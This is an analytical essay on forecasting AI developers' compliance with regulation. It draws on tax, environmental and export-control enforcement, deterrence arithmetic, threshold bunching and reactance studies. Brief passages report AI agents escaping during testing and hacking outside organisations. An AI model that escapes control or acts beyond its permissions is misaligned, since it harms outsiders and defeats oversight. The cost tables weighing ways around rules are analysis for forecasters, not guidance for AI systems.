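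Research on other industries gives some reason to doubt that a violation would lose a developer many customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that US companies caught polluting lost about as much market value as their legal penalties would explain, which suggests that damage to their reputations added little. But Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that companies that misreported their finances lost far more than their legal penalties. A plausible reason is that customers and investors punish a company that has cheated them more than one that has harmed strangers. If so, a developer that misled business customers about its model would lose more than one that hid a near miss in its own laboratory.

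The expected fine under the California-style law is only about 0.1% of the total, but the law may still affect the other rows. A statute gives customers, journalists and prosecutors a definite standard they can accuse the company of breaking.

The gain from a violation also varies from duty to duty. A large developer saves little by not publishing a safety framework, and anyone can see if it is missing. It can save much more by cutting testing short to avoid delaying a release, and outsiders may never learn that it did. This is a reason to expect more compliance with publication duties than with promises about testing, and the starting ranges reflect that difference.

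### Evidence from tax audits

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested the tax model in an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The audits found a great deal of evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, but almost none on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported to the tax authority. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no detectable effect on income reported by third parties, where there was little evasion to remove.

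So the p in the formula is the chance of being caught, not the audit rate. An authority that receives wage reports from employers can compare them with every tax return, so a worker who hides wages is almost sure to be caught even without an audit. A plumber paid in cash faces a much lower risk. Third parties such as employers reported most Danish income, which is why overall evasion was modest even though audits were rare.

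US figures show a similar pattern. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) groups income by how much of it third parties report to the tax authority:

| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Substantial third-party reporting, with tax withheld in advance (such as wages) | 1% |
| Substantial third-party reporting, no withholding | 6% |
| Little or no third-party reporting (such as the income of sole traders) | 55% |

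Taxpayers failed to pay a projected $696 billion, or 15 per cent, of their 2022 taxes voluntarily and on time. Individual income with little or no third-party reporting accounted for $179 billion of that.

Third-party reporting probably does not explain the whole difference between 1 and 55 per cent. Sole traders have to work out their expenses, so they make more honest mistakes than employees, and people who want to hide income may choose work that pays in cash. The unpaid total also includes errors and late payments. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts the annual loss from fraud at between $116 billion and $304 billion. Even the upper figure is less than half of the $696 billion, though the comparison is rough because GAO used different data and methods.

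The misreporting rates are also old. They come from audits of tax years 2014 to 2016, and the IRS projected most of the 2022 gap by assuming that people's reporting behaviour had not changed since. The IRS (2024) attributed the larger gap to economic growth and changing sources of income rather than to changed behaviour. But its method could hardly have detected a change in under-reporting behaviour, and under-reporting makes up 77 per cent of the gap. The steady 85 per cent compliance rate therefore gives a forecaster little evidence that compliance is stable.

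The effect of recent cuts at the IRS is also still unknown. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, notes that the update to the tax gap estimates due in autumn 2025 is still missing. Cohn (2026), in *IRS tax revenue reaches record high, but enforcement fell*, reports that taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025. Revenue rises with prices and incomes, and employers withhold tax from wages whether or not the IRS audits anyone, so the record does not show that enforcement is unnecessary.

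For AI rules, the forecaster should ask who besides the developer would know about a breach. A cloud company knows how much computing power it rented out, so a false compute report is risky for a developer that rents its hardware. The risk is lower for a developer that owns its data centres, or whose cloud provider is also a major investor and would lose money if regulators stopped a release. An outside victim may also know about an incident, as Hugging Face did when someone broke into its servers. If an agent escapes inside a company's own network and harms nobody outside, perhaps only a few employees will know. That kind of incident is easier to hide, much as a sole trader's income is easier to hide than wages that an employer reports to the tax authority.

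### What inspections achieve

Environmental enforcement is closer to evaluating an AI model than tax enforcement is, because environmental regulators usually have to visit a factory, while tax authorities can match documents by computer. In *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (2011), Gray and Shimshack reviewed the research, most of it on US industry. They concluded that inspections and penalties reduce later violations both at the plant concerned and at other plants whose managers hear about the enforcement.

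More inspections do not always improve compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which raised inspections to the required minimum at a randomly chosen group of plants. Inspectors visited these plants much more often and cited more of them for violations, but were no more likely to find the extreme polluters or impose costly penalties. Compliance rose only slightly, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

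The main reason was that the regulator was already using its judgement to send inspectors to the plants it suspected of the worst pollution. It also kept costly penalties mostly for extreme cases. The extra visits went to ordinary plants, whose managers had little to fear from a citation. The visits made inspectors more likely to notice a violation but barely changed p × F.

Gray and Shimshack's evidence supports putting effort into detection, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that detection deters only when a serious consequence follows. A regulator that doubled its reviews of safety frameworks but responded to faults only with polite letters should expect little change. Raising California's penalty cap from $1 million to $100 million would also do little about violations that nobody can find.

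Regulators with low caps can still put pressure on companies by treating repeat offenders more harshly. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, modelled a regulator that inspects firms with good records lightly and firms with bad records often. A firm may then obey a rule even though the fine for a first violation is less than the cost of obeying, because a violation also moves it into the closely watched group. The condition for violating becomes

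G > p × (F + V)

where V is what the firm would lose from the harsher treatment. In the example of the early release, with a $1 million fine and p at 50 per cent, V would have to be at least $199 million to deter the company. Months of extra scrutiny before each later release could cost that much.

In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated that US air pollution would do much more damage if the regulator collected the same amount in fines but ignored plants' past records. The estimate comes from a model of how plants decide to invest, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment.

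The RAISE Act's higher maximum penalty for later violations hardly matters when the gain is $100 million. Stricter audits or slower reviews for repeat offenders would matter much more, and a forecaster should look for such consequences outside the penalty clause.

### Why firms obey when fines are small

Harrington set out to explain why firms seemed to comply with environmental rules most of the time, even though inspections were infrequent and fines were rare and small. Researchers have offered several explanations, which lead to different forecasts for AI developers.

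Firms may have complied less than they appeared to, in which case better inspection would lower the measured compliance rate. Regulators who rarely inspect find few violations, as New York City's enforcement of its hiring law showed.

Developers may also comply because the rules require little beyond what they would do anyway, as was probably true of the frontier developers that made promises to the White House. If that is the reason, they will obey until a rule requires more, such as delaying a profitable release, and their past compliance will be a poor guide to what happens then.

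Other consequences of a violation, such as lawsuits, lost customers and closer scrutiny, may hurt a company more than the fine. A company worried about these consequences will try hardest to avoid violations that outsiders can see. Managers may also overestimate the chance of getting caught, particularly just after another company's penalty has been in the news. If so, compliance should rise after a well-publicised fine and fall as managers forget it. Some managers also comply because they think they ought to, which would keep compliance up even where nobody is checking.

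The evidence from AI companies does not yet show which of these explanations is right. Companies scored much better on their White House commitments to publish capabilities than on those to protect model weights, which suggests that they care most about visible promises. But the scores rest only on public evidence, so companies that protected their weights in secret would also have scored worse on that commitment. A better test would compare what developers tell a regulator before and after it gains the power to check their claims.

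Until someone runs that test, the forecaster should give most weight to the cost of complying. Nearly all the explanations predict that a company will comply when a requirement is cheap. If complying would cost $100 million, explanations based on low costs and small misjudgements no longer apply, and only large outside losses or a strong sense of duty would make the company comply.

### Thirty-six evaluators in Brussels

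The European Union has the largest fines of any current AI law, so the probability of detection matters most there. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism of the Commission over the pace of enforcement and the resources given to it.

Whether 36 people are enough depends on how many models they have to examine. Suppose 24 of them do technical work, an evaluation takes six people two months, and developers release 60 covered models and updates a year. The unit could then complete 24 evaluations a year and cover 40 per cent of releases. If an evaluation uncovers an existing breach half the time, and the Commission goes on to prove and fine half of those breaches, then

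p = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10 per cent.

That is just below the 11 per cent needed to deter the early release, even with the maximum fine. Doubling the technical staff would raise p to 20 per cent.

Choosing targets well could achieve more than hiring. If 20 of the 60 releases are major ones, the unit could evaluate all 20 and raise p for them to 25 per cent. It would have four evaluations left for the other 40 releases, where p would fall to 2.5 per cent. This is probably worthwhile, because developers have most to gain from cutting corners on major releases. But a developer that notices the pattern could put a risky change into a minor update.

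The unit can also learn about violations from outsiders. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on others' models. These are the closest thing the Office has to an employer's wage report. A whistleblower may know that a company cut its tests short, which an evaluator looking at the finished model could easily miss. Nobody has published how many tips have arrived, so it is too early to raise p by much because of these channels.

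The Office needs such sources. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post.

Even a breach that everyone knows about may bring no penalty if the law does not clearly cover it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations has raised doubts about whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the Act applies should multiply p by 0.6.

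Even an inspector with every document might find a poor choice but no violation. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers still largely decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The Act does not require them to disclose these as decisions they made. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. This would help the Office see such choices as developers make them, but would not by itself create a rule against poor ones.

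Breaches of some duties are easy to detect. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. The Commission knows whether it has received a reply, so p is close to one for an outright refusal. I would put the chance that a large developer replies to a formal request at 95 per cent or more. The starting range of 65 to 85 per cent for keeping a specific commitment is a better guide to whether the reply will be complete.

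Capacity looks weaker in the United States. The federal testing centre, CAISI, is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). If Congress passed a licensing law without expanding CAISI, developers would have to wait for its approval, and each month of delay would increase their gain from releasing without a licence. In the example, a three-month wait would raise that gain from $100 million to $300 million. With a $900 million fine, the break-even probability of detection would rise from 11 to 33 per cent. A developer would find it hard to hide the release of an unlicensed model, but much easier to hide its use inside the company.

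## Finding the ways around a rule

A company that dislikes a rule can often find a way around it at little legal risk. A forecaster who considers only whether the company will obey or break the rule will miss the options its lawyers are most likely to recommend. It helps to read a draft rule as those lawyers will, list the ways around it, and estimate which ones are worth taking for the company.

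### Scope, exemptions and categories

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) contains such a list for the EU AI Act, with types of avoision sorted by the part of the law that a company exploits.

Some avoision exploits a law's scope. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations instead. The new crops had similar qualities but did not legally count as genetically modified. An AI company might add a human who formally approves each output, then argue that its system has no autonomy and falls outside the EU AI Act. People tend to accept what an AI system recommends, so this approval may do little to improve safety.

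Another way around a rule is to exploit its exemptions. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under the scientific research exemption in the international whaling rules. The AI Act also exempts models developed solely for research, and it relaxes some duties for open-source models.

Companies can also move into a less regulated category under the same law. Chrysler designed a small 2001 car to count as a light truck, a class with looser environmental rules. The AI Act puts most duties on the "provider" of a system and fewer on the businesses that deploy it, so a company may try to be classified as a deployer.

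Yew and colleagues included only routes that would save the company money. These routes are hypotheses backed by precedent, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoision has been documented under the Act so far. The precedents show that companies and governments have used such routes, but they give no base rate, because nobody counted the seed producers and carmakers that didn't use them. Some attempts also fail. Several American defendants lost after claiming patent law's exemption for experiments while doing commercial work.

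The taxonomy is therefore most useful as a checklist. For each definition, exemption and category in the draft, the forecaster asks what a company barely covered by the rule could change to escape it. In California's SB 53, the provisions to examine closely are the threshold of 10^26 training operations, the $500 million revenue line and the definition of a critical incident.

### Ranking the routes

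Not every route on the list is worth taking. The net gain from a route is

N = S − C − p × F

where S is what the company saves by escaping the duty, C is what the route itself costs, and p × F is the expected penalty, as before. For a lawful route, p is the chance that a regulator or court rejects the company's reading of the law.

Suppose a European testing requirement would cost a developer $40 million for a new model. The developer's annual turnover is $30 billion, a fifth of it from the EU. These figures and all the others in the table are assumptions.

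| Route | Cost of the route | Expected penalty | Net gain | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the release a research project | $5m | 20% × $50m = $10m | $25m | Yes, but they may disagree about whether it is research |
| Reach the same ability with less training compute | $30m | None | $10m | Hardly |
| Report a false training total | $1m | 10% × $900m = $90m | −$51m | Hardly |
| Train a weaker model, below the threshold | $200m in lost sales | None | −$160m | Partly |
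| Leave the EU | $6bn a year in lost sales | None | About −$6bn | Yes |

The research label ranks first and leaving ranks last, but the ranking depends heavily on the fine. If the fine were California's maximum of $1 million instead of the European $900 million, the expected penalty for a false report would fall to $0.1 million and the net gain would rise to about $39 million, more than any lawful option offers. Only lawsuits, lost customers and their own scruples would then deter developers from lying.

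A regulator can count the companies that leave a market, but it may never learn how many built equally capable models with less compute. The workarounds reported in the news are therefore a biased sample of the ones companies use.

### Bunching below a threshold

When a rule applies only to firms at or above a certain size, some firms stay just below the threshold. Economists call this bunching, and they measure it by comparing the number of firms at each size with the number they would expect without the rule. They estimate the expected number by fitting a smooth curve to the counts at sizes well away from the threshold.

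In this invented example, a costly rule applies from 50 employees.

| Employees | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expected | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Firms observed | 120 | 180 | 40 | 70 | 90 |
| Difference | +20 | +80 | −60 | −30 | −10 |

The excess mass is the surplus below the threshold, 20 + 80 = 100 firms. Dividing it by the 100 firms expected at each size gives a normalised excess mass of 1. The same number of firms is missing above the threshold, where the curve predicted 300, so about a third of the firms that would have been slightly too large have stayed under it. Chance can't plausibly explain this, because a count of around 200 normally varies by about 14, the square root of 200, and the surplus is seven times that.

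France has a real threshold of this kind, since many of its labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an unusually large number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Some of those firms may have stopped hiring, which is avoidance, and others may have under-reported their staff, which is evasion. Declared firm sizes alone cannot distinguish the two.

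Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied income tax in Pakistan. Crossing certain income thresholds, which economists call notches, raised the tax rate on a person's whole income, so people just above a threshold took home less than people just below it. Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp clusters of taxpayers just below the thresholds, but most taxpayers who would have taken home more by earning less stayed where they were. They may not have known about the threshold or been able to adjust their income easily.

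Because of that inertia, the observed excess understates the incentive to move. If 60 per cent of those who would gain from moving fail to move, an excess of 100 implies that 100 / 0.4 = 250 would move if adjusting were easy. Frontier developers have lawyers and plan training runs months ahead, so inertia should hold back a far smaller share of them than of taxpayers in Pakistan.

Even so, bunching among AI models would be very hard to prove. Suppose developers release 40 large models in a year, and without a rule four would fall just below the threshold and four just above. If a third of those above moved down, as in the example, the most likely result is five below and three above. But a fair coin tossed eight times gives five or more heads 36 per cent of the time. The split would have to reach seven to one before it was unlikely to be chance, since eight tosses give seven or more heads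 only about 3.5 per cent of the time.

Real data would be harder to interpret than this. Many developers do not publish their training totals, and an outside estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. A developer may also stop at 9 × 10^25 operations because it ran out of money or data, rather than to avoid the rule. Internal planning documents would be better evidence of motive than any count of models.

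Staying under a fixed compute threshold also leaves a developer further behind each year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts the doubling time of training compute for leading systems at about six months. A developer that stopped at the threshold while its rivals kept to that pace would have a quarter of their compute after one year and a sixteenth after two. Bunching just below the threshold is therefore more likely among second-rank developers, for whom the duties are a larger share of costs and who already cannot catch the leaders in capability.

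### More ability from the same compute

A developer can stay below a threshold without accepting a weaker model, because training compute is only one source of ability. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model with a relatively small amount of extra training. Better algorithms achieve more with the same compute, and a model can also use more computation on each answer after training.

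If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 8 × 10^25 next year. It would be just as dangerous, but a rule with a 10^26 threshold would no longer cover it, even if its developer wasn't trying to avoid the rule. As with incident reports, the compliance rate could stay at 100 per cent while the rule covered fewer of the dangerous cases each year.

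Legislators can close some of these gaps. SB 53, for example, counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total training compute. But a student model that learned from a much larger teacher may still have a small total, and a regulator would have to decide how much of the teacher's training compute to include.

### Delaying a launch or leaving a market

Moving a company's headquarters does little against the AI Act, which covers models placed on the EU market wherever the developer is based. Keeping a product out of Europe does work, and large technology companies have done so several times:

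- Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, while it dealt with questions from Ireland's privacy regulator.
- Meta launched its social network Threads in July 2023 and brought it to the EU in December.
- Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features because of the EU's Digital Markets Act. European iPhones got them about five months after American ones.
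- Meta told the news site Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still denied European companies the right to use its multimodal models directly, though their customers could use products built on them.

In the first three cases the company arrived within about five months, which fits the incentives. The developer in the ranking table earns $500 million a month in the EU, so leaving for good would cost it $6 billion a year. Delaying a new model that would bring in a tenth as much would cost $50 million a month, which the company may tolerate while its lawyers finish their work or it presses for concessions.

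These examples probably overstate how often companies hold products back, since journalists report missing products and ignore the many that launch on time. Most of the examples also arose from privacy or competition law. For a large, rich market with ordinary AI safety duties, a reasonable starting estimate is that 10 to 25 per cent of major launches will be at least a month late for regulatory reasons, and that under 3 per cent of large developers will leave in a given year. The estimate for leaving should be higher in a small market, where developers pay the same compliance costs to reach fewer customers.

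A company that withholds a product because of a rule has not broken it and should count as compliant. The withdrawal should be recorded separately as a downside of the rule. The safety benefit may still be small, since the model exists elsewhere and some users inside the market will reach it.

### Checking a reported training total

A false compute report ranked third only because of the assumed 10 per cent chance of detection. That chance depends on what a regulator can check. Ansari writes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none has set up an independent technical way to verify them.

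Ansari reviewed 20 proposed hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI compute and rated how close each is to use. Cloud billing records are ready to use now, but each provider sees only its own customers' records.

Even complete billing records can leave a wide gap. Suppose a cloud company reports that a developer used 50,000 chips for 70 days, and that each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second. Chips never run at full speed during training. If they averaged 30 per cent of it, the total is

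50,000 × 10^15 × 0.30 × (70 × 86,400 seconds) = 9 × 10^25.

At 40 per cent the total is 1.2 × 10^26. The same bill could therefore come from a developer that honestly reports a total just under a 10^26 threshold or from one that crossed the threshold and filed a false report. A regulator would need the developer's training logs to tell the two apart. Billing records would much more reliably expose a developer that reports a tenth of its true total.

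Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. False alarms are a problem even without disguise. Suppose customers describe 1,000 large computing jobs as something other than AI training, but ten of them are training runs. Software that is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 innocent jobs, so about five out of six investigations would find nothing.

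A tamper-resistant meter on each chip would give regulators a more direct count of compute. Current chips contain counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by a dishonest owner. Ansari relays an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip firms started in January 2027, regulators could begin relying on such meters sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Until then, a forecast for compute reporting should rest mainly on the developer's incentives and on who else would know about a false report.

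### Chip smuggling as a test of compute rules

US controls on exports of AI chips to China are the nearest existing test of a compute rule that companies have strong incentives to evade. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips, which Chinese companies badly want. Chips should also be easier to track than numbers in a report because they are physical objects.

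Estimates of diversion, the movement of chips to forbidden buyers or uses, are still very wide. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months.

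The count from prosecutions is firmer but much smaller. By November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. A charge does not prove smuggling, and the charges cover only cases that investigators found, so they cannot be used to calculate a diversion rate.

The largest case in the news concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and the Department of Justice later took over a criminal investigation. In a joint statement on 17 November, the two departments announced no charges against the company and referred to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

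AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters story, describes internal Megaspeed records of $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Some of the largest contracts were with a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The records do not show who used the computing power, and they do not show any hardware reaching China.

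That last point matters because Chinese companies could use such chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in other countries, which the earlier rules did not fully cover. In the terms of Yew and colleagues, this is a gap in scope, because the rules mainly restricted where the chips went, and companies could use them remotely. A forecaster who counted every Chinese customer of an overseas data centre as a smuggler would be confusing avoidance with evasion.

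Other reports raise doubts about the checks on Megaspeed. Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company in June 2025. But Malaysian trade records list at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips arriving for Megaspeed that November, according to Bloomberg findings cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia also gave US officials a count of the chips it had sold to Megaspeed through partners, which Bloomberg found was 50,000 too low. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they held no Megaspeed hardware.

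None of this proves that chips went to China, or that Nvidia misled anyone on purpose. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that inspections by US officials, Malaysian officials and Nvidia found no violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, but was still investigating Megaspeed and others.

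The US put Megaspeed and six other companies, including the Alibaba subsidiary, on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, on 23 November. It can list a company merely for posing a significant risk of future involvement in activities against US interests (Federal Register, 2025). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the government relied on such a risk and did not say that any diversion had occurred. The listing therefore resolves the question "Will the US blacklist Megaspeed by the end of 2026?" as yes, but does not settle whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

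The affair suggests a limit to third-party reporting. Danish employers report wages accurately partly because they gain little by hiding them. A chip seller, by contrast, earns money from each sale and may not know where the hardware is once a partner resells it. If a compute rule relies on reports from chip firms or cloud companies, the forecaster should check whether those companies would lose business by reporting truthfully.

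The US government also took about four years to deal with remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published in November, requires licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It also requires licences for such exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion high.

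The new rule also has possible loopholes. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed, and companies that run these systems may also train advanced models. How easily companies can avoid the rule will depend largely on what counts as "significant" computing power. Trade may also shift to countries outside the five. The bureau says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and can add countries to the list. An early sign of such a shift would be a jump in chip imports by a neighbouring country in the first half of 2027.

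There should be much less evasion of domestic compute reporting than of these controls. Smugglers can work through brokers and short-lived companies abroad, while a frontier developer is publicly known, has many employees who know how large its training runs are, and has far more to lose from a criminal case. A sensible starting estimate is a 1 to 5 per cent chance that a given frontier developer files a deliberately false training total in a given year. For a little-known company that buys chips through intermediaries, the estimate should be several times higher.

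## Judging whether a mandate will provoke defiance

The estimates so far assume that a company compares what it would gain by breaking a rule with what it would lose. But people sometimes resist a rule even when obeying would serve them better, because they resent being told what to do. If that were common, a strict AI rule could produce less compliance than a mild one. Psychologists have tested this mostly with vaccine mandates, and their results seem to conflict.

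### How reactance works

Reactance is the anger and the urge to restore a freedom that people feel when someone threatens or removes it. The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, set out four steps:

1. A person has a freedom, which means knowing about it and feeling able to use it.
2. Something threatens the freedom or takes it away.
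3. The person feels reactance.
4. The person tries to restore the freedom.

The theory predicts that a licensing law would anger a programmer who regularly publishes model weights more than it would anger a hobbyist who could never afford a training run of 10^26 operations, because only the programmer would lose a freedom they could use.

People can restore a freedom directly, by doing what the rule forbids. When the United States raised the drinking age from 18 to 21, college students who were now too young drank more. People can also restore a freedom indirectly, by encouraging others to break the rule or by attacking whoever made it. An angry developer may therefore sue or donate to a political campaign while keeping a perfect compliance record.

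The theory predicts that reactance grows with the severity of the threat and the share of a person's freedoms it affects, and is stronger when nothing else meets the same need as the threatened freedom. Rosenberg and colleagues find good support for the prediction about severity, and for the effect of commanding words such as "must", but very little research on the other two predictions.

Researchers measure reactance as a passing state by asking people how angry they feel about a rule and what they think of it, and as a lasting trait with statements such as "When someone forces me to do something, I feel like doing the opposite." The trait scales are controversial, and some psychologists suspect they mainly measure bad temper. *Reactance, Decisional Procrastination, and Hesitation* cites reliability scores of 0.48 to 0.63 for the four parts of a widely used scale, below the customary minimum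 of 0.70. Given these doubts, a forecaster shouldn't put much weight on claims that a profession such as software engineering attracts reactant people.

### Why the vaccine experiments disagree

Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm (2021), in *Reactance revisited*, asked 973 Germans and 1,394 Americans to imagine that COVID-19 vaccination was voluntary, mandatory or in short supply. The mandate mainly angered people who had already said they didn't want the vaccine. Among the Americans, anger at the mandate (reactance) was about 0.7 points lower for each extra point of willingness to be vaccinated, with both measured on seven-point scales.

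The shortage angered the people who did want the vaccine. In both cases, people resented losing the option they would have chosen. By the same logic, a three-month licensing review should anger a developer that planned to release next week much more than one that had already planned three months of tests.

Angrier people were more willing to protest and to look for ways to avoid the restriction. Under the mandate, they were also slightly less willing to get an unrelated chickenpox vaccine.

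Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, looked for similar spillovers. Their total of 4,629 participants makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because only 993 Germans and 579 Americans took part in the experiments and the rest only answered surveys.

In the German experiment, each extra point of reactance was associated with a 0.20-point drop in intention to get a flu shot. The mandate raised average reactance by 0.94 points, so reactance would account for a drop of about 0.19 points on the seven-point scale. But in the same analysis, the mandate's estimated effect apart from reactance was +0.20 points, which cancels that drop. This estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be zero.

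The average hides a split between opponents and supporters of mandates. Among opponents who received no explanation of the policy, anger lowered the intention to get a flu shot by 0.85 points. Among supporters, who were less annoyed by a mandate than by a voluntary policy, the same route raised it by 0.29 points. If everyone were a clear opponent or a clear supporter, and the mandate had no other effect, average intention would fall once opponents exceeded

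0.29 / (0.29 + 0.85) = 25 per cent of the population.

If the other effect is +0.20, the break-even share rises to 43 per cent. Either way, the forecaster needs to know how many people oppose the rule as well as how angry they are.

Albarracin, Jung and colleagues (2021) reported more encouraging results from four American studies in *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate*. In the largest, 606 adults imagined that their employer either required a vaccine against a new disease or left the choice to them. Average intention to get vaccinated was 3.59 out of 5 with the requirement and 3.36 without it. The increase was about as large among people high in trait reactance (from 3.26 to 3.48) as among people low in it.

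Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers compared. Albarracin and colleagues compared everyone's intention to do the required thing with and without the requirement. The German-led teams mostly traced what angry people intended to do. Suppose 60 people in 100 would take a vaccine voluntarily, and a mandate persuades 20 of the other 40 but puts off five of the original 60. Uptake rises to 75, so a researcher looking at the average would call the mandate a success, even though one studying angry people would find the five it drove away.

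The correlation between anger and refusal also overstates how much anger contributes to refusal, because researchers can randomly assign mandates but not anger. Someone who thinks a vaccine is dangerous will be angry about a mandate to take it, but would have refused it anyway. In the American experiment in *Vaccination policy reactance*, everyone read about a mandate of some kind, so the results can't show how many would have gotten vaccinated without one.

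One team also grouped people by trait reactance, a general dislike of orders, while Sprengholz and colleagues grouped them by their view of the particular vaccine or mandate. That view predicted anger well. For an AI rule, a forecaster will learn more by asking developers what they think of the specific duty than by asking whether they dislike regulation.

Who gives the order may matter too. Germans in a panel survey said they would be less willing to have the COVID-19 vaccine if the government enforced it than if it were voluntary (Schmelz and Bowles, 2021, *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism, social norms, and crowding out*). The Americans in Albarracin and colleagues' experiments were mostly responding to an employer, in a country where schools and hospitals already require vaccinations.

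In the American results, the requirement lowered the feeling of obligation from 3.29 to 2.98 among people high in trait reactance, even though it raised their intention to comply. These people seem to have planned to obey without feeling that they ought to. If so, a regulator should worry that their compliance may depend on continued enforcement, though the experiment didn't test that.

All of these answers are about imagined rules, but people also describe resisting real ones. In focus groups for *Psychological reactance, misinformation, and distrust* (Huang, Huschka and colleagues, 2024), one Arizona mother called the vaccine great for the elderly but said her family would refuse it mainly because of the mandates. Such accounts show that the reaction exists but not how common it is. In *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung (2023) reviewed the wider evidence,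 including actual uptake, and found little sign of backfire across whole populations, though they thought it possible among groups strongly opposed to mandates. Jung also worked on the Albarracin experiments.

### Control that signals distrust

People may also do less because they take a rule as a sign of distrust. Economists call this control aversion, a form of motivational crowding-out, in which an outside incentive weakens a person's own reasons for doing something.

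Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, used a game to test whether imposing a requirement can backfire. One player, the principal, could set a minimum for how much another, the agent, had to do for them. The agent then chose how much to do. Most agents did less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those who did less said they took it as a sign of distrust. In *Distrust*, the 2004 version of the paper, most principals set no minimum, and on average got more from their agents as a result.

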